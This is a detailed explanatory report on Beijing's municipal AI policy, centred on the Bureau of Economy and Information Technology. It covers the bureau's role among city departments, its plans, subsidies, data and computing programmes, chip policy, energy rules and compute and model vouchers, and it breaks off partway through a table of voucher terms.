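# The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology and Beijing's local AI policy

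## The bureau, its powers and the other bodies that make Beijing's AI policy

The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (北京市经济和信息化局) is the city government department responsible for industry, software and digital infrastructure. The AI sector it oversees had 1,048 core companies in October 2022, 29% of the national total, according to a bureau white paper summarised in Huanqiu's (环球网) *北京加快建设人工智能创新策源地*. Some of these companies build "large models", the usual Chinese policy term for AI models that are trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Since 2023 the municipal government ("the city") has published a series of plans to help these companies get computing power, data, customers and money. Several departments write Beijing's AI policy, and the city itself issued the two best-known documents, although people often credit the bureau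 with all of the plans.

### A city department under a ministry's guidance

The bureau took its present form in 2018, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a reorganisation of the municipal government. The reorganisation turned the Beijing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology into a bureau and gave it a second title, the city's Big Data Administration. That second title helps explain why later rules gave an industry department such a large role in public data.

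Jiang Guangzhi is both the bureau's director and its Party secretary. Qianlong (千龙网, 2026), in *市民对话一把手 提案办理面对面*, gave him both titles when announcing his public question session of 6 November 2026. The session was about factory tourism, which suggests how broad his job is.

In the 2026 budget statement of the bureau (北京市经济和信息化局), its main duty is to carry out central Party policy on industry, software and information services, and "informatisation", meaning the spread of information technology through government and the economy. It must also meet the requirements of the city's own Party committee. Its national counterpart is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and officials use a particular word for the relation between the two. A year-end review of Beijing's industrial work in China Electronics News (中国电子报) placed the programme for 2026 under the ministry's "guidance".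 In Chinese administration that is a weaker tie than "leadership": the city appoints the director and pays the staff, while the ministry supplies national policy, some money and a good many competitions. (Beijing entrants won 37 projects in one of the ministry's AI contests, more than those of any other place, by Huanqiu's account.)

The bureau has 31 internal offices and eight affiliated institutions. No office has AI in its name. Several offices share the AI work, including those for the digital industry, software services and information infrastructure. The information infrastructure office also manages network security. Other offices handle food, medicines, cars, radio spectrum, nuclear emergencies and Beijing's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

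### Money, plans and a coordinating role

The bureau has budgeted 5.90 billion yuan for 2026, up 15.6% from its initial 2025 budget of 5.11 billion. Projects account for 96% of the 2026 budget, or 5.67 billion yuan, and staff and running costs for the rest. The bureau attributes the increase to more project funding for what Chinese officials call "high, precise and cutting-edge" industries (高精尖).

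This budget covers every industry the bureau oversees, so it sets only an upper limit, probably a very loose one, on what the bureau can spend on AI in the year. It excludes whatever other departments spend on AI.

The bureau does not control funding alone. It issued the rules for the project fund jointly with the city's finance bureau, and reprinted them in its *北京工业年鉴 2025* (2025), an industrial yearbook covering 2024. But it can decide what to support and on what terms. In April 2025 it offered up to 30 million yuan to eligible software companies that help other industries use large models, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Unveils Eight Measures to Boost AI's Support for Real Economy* (2025). The Beijing News (新京报, 2026) reported in *首都产业经济韧性彰显、创新增强* that by July 2026 the bureau was also supporting industrial firms that buy tokens, the units of text by which AI providers bill their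 customers. This makes AI cheaper for firms that meet the conditions. Most of the bureau's leverage over companies comes from conditional support like this.

The bureau also issues plans. In May 2026 it issued one for AI in factories and their networks, with targets for 2028 of 100 industrial datasets, 50 suppliers of AI solutions and 100 industrial agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Lu (路, 2026) writes in *北京推动人工智能赋能工业互联网高质量发展* that the bureau intends to meet these targets by seeking support from national ministries, coordinating with district governments and combining national and city funds. In November the bureau issued a plan for 2026 to 2028 on embodied robots, machines in which AI controls a physical body. Li (李, 2026), in *实施六大工程 北京加快推动具身智能机器人产业发展*, names the bureau as the plan's only author. Plans like these don't compel companies to do anything, but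 companies and district governments can use them to see what the city is likely to fund and adjust to it.

The bureau's broadest authority comes from a local law, the *Regulations for Promoting Digital Economy in Beijing* (2022). The Standing Committee of the Beijing Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, passed the regulations on 25 November, and they took effect on 1 January 2023. Article 5 makes the bureau responsible for "organizing, coordinating, and guiding" the promotion of the digital economy. The bureau draws up the plans, helps carry out the measures and pushes major projects forward. Other articles put it in charge, with other departments, of local technical standards, the rules for cataloguing public data and the annual list of data that the city will open to the public.

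The second paragraph of Article 5 assigns work on the digital economy to departments in some twenty other fields, from education and finance to policing and cyberspace, each within its own responsibilities. The bureau can call these departments together and propose a plan, but Article 5 does not give it the power to overrule them.

### How the departments divide the work

Five bodies matter most for AI.

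| Body | Main part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| The bureau | AI as an industry: software companies, factories, robots, computing infrastructure; coordination of the digital economy |
| Science and technology commission | Research, core technology and laboratories; it shares an administration with Zhongguancun Science Park, the city's technology district |
| Development and reform commission | Economy-wide planning, including the use of AI across sectors |
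| Cyberspace office | Online content and security; filing (备案), the national procedure for submitting public-facing algorithms and generative AI services to the cyberspace authorities |
| Government services and data bureau | Public data and digital government services |

Responsibilities are less clearly divided in practice, because departments issue many plans together. The order of their names is a clue to which one led. For example, the science commission is listed first on a 2025 plan for AI in scientific research. Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) describes the plan as China's first local policy on that subject.

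*Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the development and reform commission, the bureau and the science commission jointly wrote the July 2024 plan for spreading AI through the economy. The city's register of departmental rules is better evidence of who led the drafting than the order in which the three are named. The October 2024 list from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Justice (北京市司法局, 2024) names the development and reform commission as the body that submitted the plan, under that commission's own document number. This indicates that the bureau co-wrote the plan but did not lead the drafting.

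Responsibility for public data has probably moved to the government services and data bureau since the regulations of 2022. Those regulations put a separate body, the Beijing Big Data Centre, in charge of collecting, cleaning and sharing the data. The centre is not among the eight affiliated institutions in the economy and information technology bureau's 2026 budget statement, which is consistent with a transfer of this work after a later reorganisation. The two bureaus still work together on matters that involve both industry and data. In January 2026 they issued measures on commercial satellite data with the science commission and the planning commission (Lu [路], 2026, *北京大力促进商业卫星遥感数据资源开发利用*).

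### The AI task force

The city also has an AI task force (人工智能专班) to coordinate its departments. The fullest description of it is in the April 2023 consultation draft from the science commission (北京市科学技术委员会), *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）（征求意见稿）*. The commission proposed to strengthen the task force, put the vice-mayor for science in charge and specify each member department's duties. It also proposed yearly work plans, checks on whether departments had carried them out, and a channel to the national ministries.

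There is good evidence that the task force exists, since the commission wrote of strengthening it rather than creating it. The commission's explanatory note to the draft, 北京市科学技术委员会's *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, mentions a stronger task force and coordination among departments but does not specify who would lead. The claim that a vice-mayor heads the task force therefore rests on a clause in a consultation draft, which is only a proposal. The clause does show that the commission wanted the vice-mayor responsible for science in charge.

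### Who wrote the four main documents

That draft became the 2023 Plan, the city's programme for 2023 to 2025 to make Beijing a globally influential centre of AI innovation. The science commission ran the consultation, and the municipal government issued the final text on 30 May 2023 (Beijing Business Today 北京商报, *北京将推动国产人工智能芯片突破*, 2023). The city's English version, *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023), also bears the municipal government's name. The final version kept the draft's structure of sixteen tasks in five areas.

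The city wrote the 2023 Measures, a set of 21 steps to promote general AI, to carry out the Plan. They came from much the same bodies as the Plan. The science commission put out a draft for comment in May 2023, and the municipal government's General Office issued the final version. The city announced the Plan and the Measures together on 30 May at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023).

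"General AI" is one translation of 通用人工智能, which in these policies mostly covers large models and the work around them. Beijing Municipal Government (2023) translates the term in the Measures as "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", CSET uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence", and China Daily uses "general AI". An English reader who sees only "AGI" may conclude that the city set out to build a machine with human-level abilities, but the Chinese term does not necessarily mean that.

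The bureau shares responsibility for the other two documents. In May 2023 it launched the Partner Programme with two other agencies to link model developers with suppliers of computing, data, applications and investment. In April 2024 it and the Beijing Communications Administration jointly issued the Computing Plan, which covers computing infrastructure for 2024 to 2027. The title, as reprinted in the bureau's yearbook, names both bodies. The communications administration is the industry ministry's telecoms regulator for Beijing, not a city department.

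So the bureau issued neither the Plan nor the Measures, and it issued the other two documents jointly with other bodies. The confusion is understandable because the bureau released its white paper in early 2023, a few months before the Plan, and people discussing it were already talking about making Beijing a source of AI innovation, the phrase later used in the Plan's title. Who issued a document also matters in practice, because a document from the municipal government is an instruction to every department and district in Beijing, and the bureau cannot give such instructions on its own authority.

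### Policy before 2023

The science commission has played a leading part in Beijing's AI policy from the start. The city issued its first guidelines on the AI industry in 2017. On 14 November 2018 it followed them with an action plan and a new research institute, now known as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The commission's director, Xu Qiang, explained the plan to the press, and the Ministry of Science and Technology provided the central government's guidance, according to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018).

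In 2019 the same ministry made Beijing the site of China's first national pilot zone for "new-generation" AI. The industry ministry later gave Beijing another zone, for AI applications. The zones have easily confused names, but the science commission's draft of April 2023 lists them separately. A bureau official describing the city's priorities in early 2023 singled out the industry ministry's zone. The division between research and industry in Beijing thus follows a division between two national ministries.

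The bureau's role in AI policy comes through the digital economy. In 2021 the city adopted a plan to become a world "benchmark city" in that field, which it later published in English as Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan of Beijing Municipality for Accelerating the Development of Benchmark City* (2024). In the plan, adopted well before ChatGPT's release, the city called for models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Chinese AI chips and "independent and controllable" technologies. The Chinese term, 自主可控, also translated as "self-reliant and controllable", describes technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers who could cut off supply.

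The benchmark plan also set a computing target of 3,000 gigaflops per person. Later policies use petaflops (10^15 operations a second) and exaflops (10^18, or 1,000 petaflops). For a city of about 22 million people, the target is roughly 66 exaflops.

Also in 2021, the city adopted its 14th Five-Year Plan for advanced industries, which treated AI as one part of the wider information technology industry. Later policies drew on it, including the measures on home-grown information technology in Beijing Municipal Government's *Several Policies and Measures of Beijing Municipality on Accelerating the Development of* (2023). The Beijing News (新京报, 2026) reported in *北京发布"十五五"时期高精尖产业发展规划和数字经济发展规划* that the successor plan of September 2026, which bureau officials presented, raised AI to one of two new "pillar" industries that the city wants to build into clusters worth a trillion yuan each. In January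 2026, the city had already set a target of growing the core AI industry past a trillion yuan within two years. The target was in the action plan that followed the 2023 Plan, and Wang (王, 2026) described the action plan's launch.

Beijing missed the benchmark plan's main economic target, which was for the digital economy to reach about 50% of the city's output by 2025. The share that year was 46.4%, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Value Added in Digital Economy Exceeds 2.4 Trillion Yuan in 2025* (2026). The new five-year plan for the digital economy sets a target of more than 50% by 2030.

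## How the city supports large-model developers

On 13 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the bureau published a white paper on the city's AI industry in 2022. In it, the bureau promised to help Beijing's leading companies build a large model that could match ChatGPT. TechNode's *Beijing city government announces plan to support AI development* (2023) translates the goal as a model "benchmarked against ChatGPT". Caixin's *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the bureau also pledged to develop an "application ecology" around the model.

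The bureau had some reason for confidence. It counted more than 40,000 core AI specialists in Beijing, 60% of the national total, and Huanqiu pointed to Wudao 2.0, a Beijing model with 1.75 trillion parameters. But a high parameter count doesn't guarantee a good model, and Nanhai Today (2023) reported in June that Chinese models, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, still trailed GPT-4 in language understanding, knowledge and completeness of answers. The science commission was franker than the bureau about the causes. Its April draft of the 2023 Plan listed weak original research, dependence on others for some core technologies, a shortage of senior specialists and scattered commercial use.

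### The Measures and the Plan of May 2023

The 2023 Measures contain 21 steps in five parts, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's English summary. Three steps concern computing, with the city using commercial cloud providers immediately and building public computing centres for later. Three more concern data. The five steps on models are closer to research and cover training algorithms, tools for cleaning and labelling data, public platforms for testing models, software that runs on AI chips, and other possible routes to general AI, such as brain-inspired systems.

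Six steps cover applications in government services, medicine, scientific research, finance, autonomous driving and urban management. In most of these fields a public body holds the data or is the customer, so the city can offer developers something a private investor can't. The last four steps cover supervision, including help with security assessments and filing.

Under the 2023 Plan, the city aimed for a core AI industry of 300 billion yuan by 2025, growing by more than 10% a year, according to Global Times' *AI industry scale in Beijing expected to reach 300b yuan by 2025* (2023). In its drafting note, the science commission added a figure of more than 1 trillion yuan for the wider industries that AI would affect and stated the aim of replacing foreign products. The city also promised to cultivate "unicorns" (private companies worth over a billion dollars), attract early investors and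 help companies list on stock exchanges.

### How the Partner Programme works

The Partner Programme started in the same month with 39 partners. Companies could join by invitation or apply, as South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models* describes. There are five kinds of partner:

| Partner | What it supplies | Among the first 39 |
|---|---|---|
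| Computing | Processing capacity for training and tuning | Alibaba Cloud, Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center |
| Data | Training datasets | Nine members, including the Beijing Big Data Centre |
| Model | Large models for others to build on | Baidu, Alibaba, 360 Security Technology |
| Application | Business problems and a place to try a model | |
| Investment | Capital | |

Heide names the second computing partner and the data centre in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI.

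A bureau official said the city would reserve a block of computing capacity, with priority for teams training large models and start-ups tuning them for an industry, Nanhai Today reported. Heide reads the documents as promising subsidies too. The bureau also promised open datasets for medicine, education, government and office tools. The programme introduces developers to organisations with problems suited to their models. If a developer and an organisation sign a contract and the product goes into use, it counts towards the programme's goal of more than ten commercial applications a year.

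The bureau is acting mostly as a broker here. One awkward feature of the arrangement is that Alibaba rents out computing power and builds its own models, so a small developer may depend on a competitor for capacity. (Alibaba also owns the South China Morning Post.)

The first results came on 2 July 2023, at the Global Digital Economy Conference in Beijing. Partners signed ten projects, ten organisations released 18 training datasets, and the organisers announced a second batch of 63 companies, according to *Beijing municipal government departments have taken the lead in initiating a first-of-the-kind* (Yuan, 2023). At least one of the ten projects, a model for the information and communications industry from Yuan's own publication, JW Insights, was still under development.

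The city's government services department also released a large model at the conference for answering questions about public services. About a year later, the science commission judged that models in this field could not yet give the public precise answers. Its report on industry uses, *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告*, recommended that officials use them internally first, because a wrong answer makes more work for the staff who must explain it.

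The bureau's partners renewed the programme in 2024. Twenty-four companies also founded an alliance for large-model applications at an industry conference on 29 February, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Second Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation and Development Conference Held* (2024).

### Where the training data comes from

The 18 datasets of July 2023 totaled more than 500T, presumably terabytes. They included the archive of People's Daily, the Party newspaper, and a collection of national laws. Texts like these carry little legal or political risk for a developer, but they are narrow training material for a model that has to talk to ordinary people.

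For specialised work, developers need examples labelled by people who know the field, as well as raw text. In the Measures, the city proposed an online platform with incentives for professionals to do this labelling. It also planned "data training bases". In the 2024 plan for spreading AI through the economy, the departments described them, in CSET's translation, as places where developers would find data, computing power, development tools and open-source communities together.

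The city's largest asset is the data its own departments hold. Beijing Business Today reported that under the 2023 Plan, the city would sort this data into zones by subject and explore authorised operation, in which a chosen operator runs a zone and offers access to its data. For a contest the science commission ran in 2024, the government services and data bureau prepared material from the housing fund and the traffic authorities, removed sensitive details and let contestants take it away for training. Bank of Beijing let teams work only on its own premises. Beijing Friendship Hospital did the same with its liver patients' records, even after removing identifying details.

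These restrictions protect patients and customers, but they also mean that a developer may have to install and tune its model separately at each hospital. The commission counted this among the obstacles to selling medical models. It also wrote that asking every copyright owner for permission in advance would be close to impossible, and that a workable legal balance on copyright had yet to emerge.

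Developers can also buy data through marketplaces such as the Beijing International Big Data Exchange. In March 2026 the city's General Office called for better trading rules at the exchange and for more trade in financial and medical data products, according to GMT8 Press' *Beijing* (2026). Some local governments want to subsidise data purchases. Draft measures from 2025 for the city's sub-centre, an administrative district in the east, would refund a company 10% of what it spends on data through approved exchanges, up to 1 million yuan a year.

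### From building models to using them

By 2024 Beijing had many large models but needed more customers for them. The science commission found that in 2023 organisations had mostly used the models for minor tasks, and only among their own staff. Use was starting to spread to core work, but models still produced made-up facts, a problem no one had fully solved.

The "AI+" plan of July 2024 was aimed at this problem. The three departments behind it wanted to have, by the end of 2025, 3 to 5 advanced foundation models (general models that others can build on), 100 good industry-specific models and 1,000 successful use cases. The plan assigns each field to a department. The bureau's fields include robotics, factories, digital marketing and general commercial use.

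The city selects teams to fund through a competition. For each of five flagship projects, in robotics, education, healthcare, culture and transport, it publishes the problem and selects one team. For each of the smaller pilot projects, it can select up to three. It then pays a percentage of the investment, up to 50 million yuan for major projects. Companies that use the resulting models can claim "model vouchers" towards the cost, with a limit of 100 million yuan a year on all vouchers combined.

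The bureau added its own grants in 2025. A plan for manufacturing followed in May, after the April plan for software. A company could receive up to 30 million yuan for a leading AI model, or for a general-purpose agent that makes factories markedly more efficient, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Unveils 16 Measures to Boost AI-driven Industry Upgrades* (2025). Priority simulation projects and pilot production lines making AI computers, phones and wearable devices could receive up to 50 million yuan.

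These are ceilings, and the bureau doesn't always pay in cash grants. Its project fund can also cover part of a company's loan interest, insurance or leasing costs, according to an investment guide from the Beijing Municipal Government. The city also has an AI investment fund, whose official list of investment fields includes chips, data, models and applications.

The 2026 plans go further towards deployment. In January the city announced nine initiatives and set targets of more than ten new stock-market listings and over 20 new unicorns, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). In its May industrial internet plan, the bureau offered rewards for datasets that demonstrably improve a model. It also wants software companies to repackage design and factory-management programs as modules that an AI agent can operate, as Lu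 reports. If that works, an agent could change a design or reschedule a production line using software the factory already owns.

The city's development and reform commission and other departments followed on 23 July with measures on AI agents, according to the investor site Webull. The measures cover better foundation models, agents built into devices, support for one-person companies and new ways of charging, such as payment by result. Each district must choose one priority field, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing in H1* (2026).

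### Humanoid robots

Robots were the first of the five flagship fields in the "AI+" plan, and the only one that was the bureau's sole responsibility. Humanoid robots come under "embodied AI" in these policies. Training data for them is harder to get than text, because a company can't simply download examples of how to grasp a cup.

To help create the data, the bureau planned a testing ground where robots would try out tasks in warehouses, factories, homes, hospitals and research. It would also standardise how companies record training data and build databases for different industries. Robots at work would then produce data for improving later robots. The 2024 plan set no targets for the number of robots or their abilities, so it gives little basis for judging progress.

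A robot company can combine several kinds of support. The bureau's May 2025 manufacturing plan covers next-generation robots and provides up to 30 million yuan for eligible demonstration equipment and projects. The AI investment fund also lists embodied intelligence among its fields.

### Haidian, Yizhuang and Chaoyang

Haidian, the university district in the north-west, has 16 of the 19 Beijing companies in the Hurun Research Institute's list of China's top 50 AI companies (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List*, 2026). The city and its districts announced separate measures for large models in Haidian's Zhongguancun Science City in May 2023 (Beijing Municipal Government, *ZGC Inno-tech Calls for Submission of Projects All over Globe for Competition*, 2023).

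Yizhuang, an industrial development zone in the south-east also known as Beijing E-Town, focuses on applying models. It has more than 500 companies in the AI supply chain and is building an "AI Factory" that combines computing, a "data mall", a "model supermarket" and a workshop for tuning models, according to China Daily's *Beijing E-Town's 'AI 20 Policies' ignite industrial innovation* (2025). Chaoyang, the business district in the east, has a smaller role. Its government helped with the science commission's contest, and the 2024 industry conference was held at a convention centre in the district.

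### Did the industry grow because of the policy?

The city passed its 300 billion yuan target a year early. The figures behind that statement don't all measure the same thing, however.

| Period | Amount in yuan | What officials or the press called it |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2025 | 300 billion | Scale of the core industry |
| Reported in April 2025 | Over 300 billion | Core industry revenue |
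| 2024 | Nearly 350 billion | Worth of the core industries |
| 2025 | About 450 billion | Core industry |
| Target for 2026 | Over 550 billion | Scale of the AI industry |
| Target for about the end of 2027 | Over 1 trillion | Core industry |

The revenue figure comes from a headline on the same newspaper page as Song (2025), in *AI应用爆发没有最快，只有更快*. The 2024 figure comes from the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City" with Core Industries* (2025), and the 2026 target from its *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). The science commission used another term, "core output value". Revenue measures sales, output value measures production, and "scale" could mean either. None of these sources defines the core industry, so the definition may have changed, though this is unproven.

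There is stronger reason to doubt the company counts, which very likely used different definitions. In October 2022 the bureau counted 1,048 core companies, 29% of the national total, which leaves about 2,570 elsewhere in China. In 2024 the city reported over 2,400 AI companies, half the national total, which leaves about 2,400 elsewhere. If the definition had stayed the same, the number of AI companies in the rest of China would have fallen during an AI boom.

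District figures are also hard to reconcile with the citywide total. Shijingshan, in the west, reported AI revenue of 79.27 billion yuan for the first three quarters of 2024, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing's First 'Gigafactory' of Large Models Unveiled in Shijingshan* (2024). At that rate it would earn about 106 billion yuan in a year, or 30% of the city's core AI industry. That share is implausible for a district without Haidian's concentration of AI companies, unless Shijingshan counts AI revenue more broadly than the city does.

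The targets are also hard to reconcile. Going from 450 billion yuan to 550 billion in 2026 would require growth of 22%, and reaching 1 trillion would then require growth of 82% the following year. Either the city expects growth to speed up sharply in 2027, or the 1 trillion figure includes activities that the smaller one leaves out.

The number of filed models is also a poor test. Beijing had more than 200 by January 2026, 30% of the national total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). But the sub-centre's draft offers up to 1 million yuan for a newly filed generative AI service, and a new filing is one way to qualify for the bureau's computing vouchers in 2026. Companies may therefore file models that they would not otherwise have filed.

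These figures cannot show how much of the real growth the policy caused. Beijing already led the country before 2023, and other Chinese governments were issuing their own AI plans, so there is no obvious city to compare it with. The grants are also small. Beijing's AI industry raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about 1,900 times the largest single grant on offer.

State demand may have mattered more than grants. In the public tenders that the science commission examined, manufacturing and other industrial projects accounted for the largest share of spending on large models, followed by finance, and state-owned companies led in both fields. The city can influence some of these buyers, though many state-owned companies answer to the central government. Reserved computing power and an introduction to such a customer could plausibly have made a difference to a start-up in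 2023, but Baidu and Alibaba are less likely to have needed either.

### General AI or useful applications?

Researchers disagree about when Chinese policy began to aim at general AI. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, argues that AGI is a critical objective of Chinese state planning and has been part of it since 2017. Johnson's evidence includes a phrase about "general artificial intelligence" models and theory in the central government's 2017 AI plan. Heide dates the change to April 2023, when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, first called for attention to general AI in a published summary. Heide says the 2017 plan rarely mentioned general systems, and sees the city's policies of May 2023 as a clear turn towards the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind.

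The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, in Haidian, invites recruits in its brochure to seek a "grand unified theory" of AI and create a general intelligent agent. In the Measures, the city listed general agents among the new routes it would support.

Most of the rest of the policy suggests a focus on applications. Only one of the 21 steps in the Measures is about new routes to general AI, while six are about applications. Nearly all the later targets concern industry models, use cases, datasets, agents for factories or company listings. The central government's priorities have also shifted toward applications. In its 2025 "AI+" opinions, the State Council called for faster adoption in almost every industry by 2035, although it also supported research on several kinds of AI.

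Johnson sees no conflict here and treats frontier research and deployment as parts of a single state project. The "AI+" plan gives this view some support, since the departments expected applications to help improve the underlying models. But this view would make almost any subsidy for using AI, such as one for a library's customer-service bot, evidence of a pursuit of AGI. The city's targets better fit a simpler explanation, that it funds some research on general AI and judges its departments mainly by how widely companies use existing models.

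## Computing power: targets, public platforms, vouchers and Chinese chips

The steps on computing come first in the city's English text of the 2023 Measures, ahead of those on data and models. Companies train large models on thousands of processors at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The processors have to exchange results constantly, so a developer can't replace one big cluster by renting ten small ones in different places. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, estimated in November 2025 that training a foundation model takes a cluster of about ten thousand high-end chips with exaflop-level capacity, while a centre with hundreds of petaflops is enough to tune or run a model.

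High-end chips are hard to get in China. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the country since 2022. In a case study of its own computing centre, 北电数智, an AI company owned by the city, wrote that Nvidia dominates the market abroad, while China has too little advanced chipmaking capacity and few large clusters. The company sells computing, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but the science commission had also complained about dependence on foreign chips in 2023.

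The US export controls probably sped up a policy the city already had, since its 2021 benchmark-city plan called for Chinese AI chips before the controls existed. In April 2024 the bureau offered to subsidise Chinese GPUs. Jiang, in *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*, presented the offer as part of a scramble for computing power despite the US restrictions.

Another response is to link more chips together, which can make up for slower chips but usually uses more electricity. In September 2025 more than 30 firms, including China Mobile and the server maker IEIT Systems, backed a consortium for "super-node" servers, which are built from many tightly connected AI processors. Three municipal bodies endorsed the consortium, according to *Beijing sets out plan to lead China's AI drive* (Li, 2025).

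The bureau's 2026 voucher rules also limit which chips developers can use with public money. A company gets no subsidy for computing hardware that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. The rules don't name any products, but the clause would let the central government steer developers away from a foreign chip even if the US allowed its sale.

### The Computing Plan

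The Computing Plan dates from 24 April 2024, six months after the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other national bodies published the central government's programme in the same field, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023).

The best-known target in the Computing Plan is 45 exaflops of AI computing by 2025. The bureau wanted much of it in large single clusters that could train models with trillions of parameters. It chose Haidian, Chaoyang, Yizhuang and the western districts of Shijingshan and Mentougou for exaflop-scale centres and gave priority to two clusters of 10 exaflops each. It also planned a platform to connect the city's computing centres, so that customers could find and use spare capacity.

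Other very large clusters would be built across a wider region that includes Tianjin, Hebei and Inner Mongolia, and linked by fast optical networks. China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions* connects this plan to the central government's scheme for sending data from eastern China to computing centres in the west. Beijing had been pushing data centres outwards for some years. In its 2021 data-centre rules, the city steered facilities that could tolerate some delay to Hebei and Tianjin, and told districts to replace centres that mostly stored old data with ones that did AI computing. Commercial operators also had to generate 30,000 to 80,000 yuan in tax a year per server rack, depending on the zone.

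The 2027 target is the *ability* to build AI computing centres that are 100% self-reliant and controllable. Jiang's translation, "self-sufficiency over smart computing infrastructure", is easy to misread as a promise that all of Beijing's computing will run on Chinese chips. The bureau could meet the target by showing it can build one all-Chinese centre, even if others still used Nvidia chips.

In July 2024, Tianjin's government set a target for more than 60% of the chips in the city's computing centres to be Chinese by 2026, according to the text carried by Laoyaoba. This target can be checked by counting chips. Officials in Beijing have reported totals for computing power without a breakdown by chip, so nobody can work out the Chinese share from them.

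### Energy limits

The Computing Plan limits energy use through power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. The remaining electricity goes mainly to cooling and power supply losses, so a centre that used electricity only for computing would have a PUE of 1.

Suppose the computers in a centre use 100 GWh a year. At a PUE of 1.35, the limit for existing centres, the whole site needs 135 GWh. At 1.25, the usual limit for new and expanded centres, it needs 125 GWh, and at 1.15, the limit for large advanced ones, it needs 115 GWh. PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do, so a centre full of inefficient chips can still have an excellent PUE.

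The detailed rules for older sites are in the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案（2024-2027年）*, which applies to data centres that use at least 5 million kWh a year. Since 2026, operators above the 1.35 PUE limit have paid a surcharge on the electricity they use in excess of it. The rate is 0.2 yuan per kWh for sites with a PUE of up to 1.7 and 0.5 yuan for sites above that. A site whose computing equipment uses 100 GWh a year at a PUE of 1.5 has an excess of 15 GWh and pays 3 million yuan a year. At a PUE of 1.8, it would pay 22.5 million yuan.

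The bureau also set 2025 goals for renewable electricity, with the highest, 40%, for the least efficient sites (those above 1.35) and 20% for those at 1.2 or below. Under the Computing Plan, operators are to move or close inefficient sites that they can neither renovate nor turn into AI computing centres.

Progress has been slower than the bureau hoped. In 2024 it aimed for an average PUE below 1.35 by 2027. The city's digital-economy plan for 2026 to 2030 gives a 2025 figure of 1.40 for existing centres and sets a binding target of below 1.35 by 2030, so the city seems to have allowed three more years. It has also added a measure closer to useful output, tokens produced per kWh, which it wants to raise from 5 million to 20 million by 2030.

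### Subsidies for chips and data centres

Jiang described the chip subsidy of April 2024 as part of a draft, but the Computing Plan as issued includes the same offer. Companies that buy "self-reliant and controllable" GPUs can receive a proportion of their investment. The bureau gave neither the percentage nor a total budget, so companies could not tell how much they would save.

Under Yizhuang's 2025 guide to its chip subsidy, the zone's administration refunds up to 10% of what a cloud company spends on servers with Chinese AI chips, to a maximum of 10 million yuan a year. The company must install the servers in the zone, use only Chinese AI chips for the service and have at least five business customers for it. Companies that have already received city money for buying Chinese chips can't claim. The subsidy doesn't cover rewriting software for a new chip, so a 10% discount is modest for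 companies that have to do that.

Operators upgrading older data centres can apply for city money through their district. Grants for energy-saving work pay up to 1,200 yuan per tonne of coal equivalent saved. Grants for saving water, cutting carbon or adding renewable energy cover up to 30% of the eligible investment. Both are limited to 30 million yuan per project. The bureau can separately support owners that convert an old site into an AI computing centre, but the same site can't receive both types of support.

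### Compute vouchers and model vouchers

A compute voucher refunds part of the price of renting AI computing power from an unrelated supplier. The bureau has funded these vouchers from its industrial project fund and has changed the eligibility rules every year.

The 2024 rules suited smaller customers, because a company reached the maximum refund with a bill of 10 million yuan. Under the 2025 rules the same company would have received nothing, since projects to train large models had to spend at least 80 million yuan on computing, and platforms that rent out models also had to handle a trillion tokens a day. In 2026 the bureau shifted its support towards research institutes, which can recover up to half of their costs for work on subjects such as robots, agents and "world models" (models that predict how an environment will change). It also brought back small grants, for open-source projects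 and newly filed models.

Open-source developers don't have to apply. They publish their project on an approved platform, an agency selects the projects to support, and the platform handles the claim.

The bureau's 2024 model-voucher rules covered schools and hospitals as well as companies, but only for the use of filed models. Users could recover 50% of the first million yuan they spent on using a model over the internet, 25% of the next four million and 10% of the rest. A hospital with a bill of 3 million yuan could recover 1 million.

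Yizhuang has its own vouchers of both kinds, under its compute-voucher guide and its model-voucher guide for the first half of 2026. It budgets 100 million yuan a year for each kind.

| Voucher | Who pays | Who qualifies | What is refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | The bureau | Software and manufacturing companies working on industry models | Up to 20% of rental, at most 2 million yuan a year |
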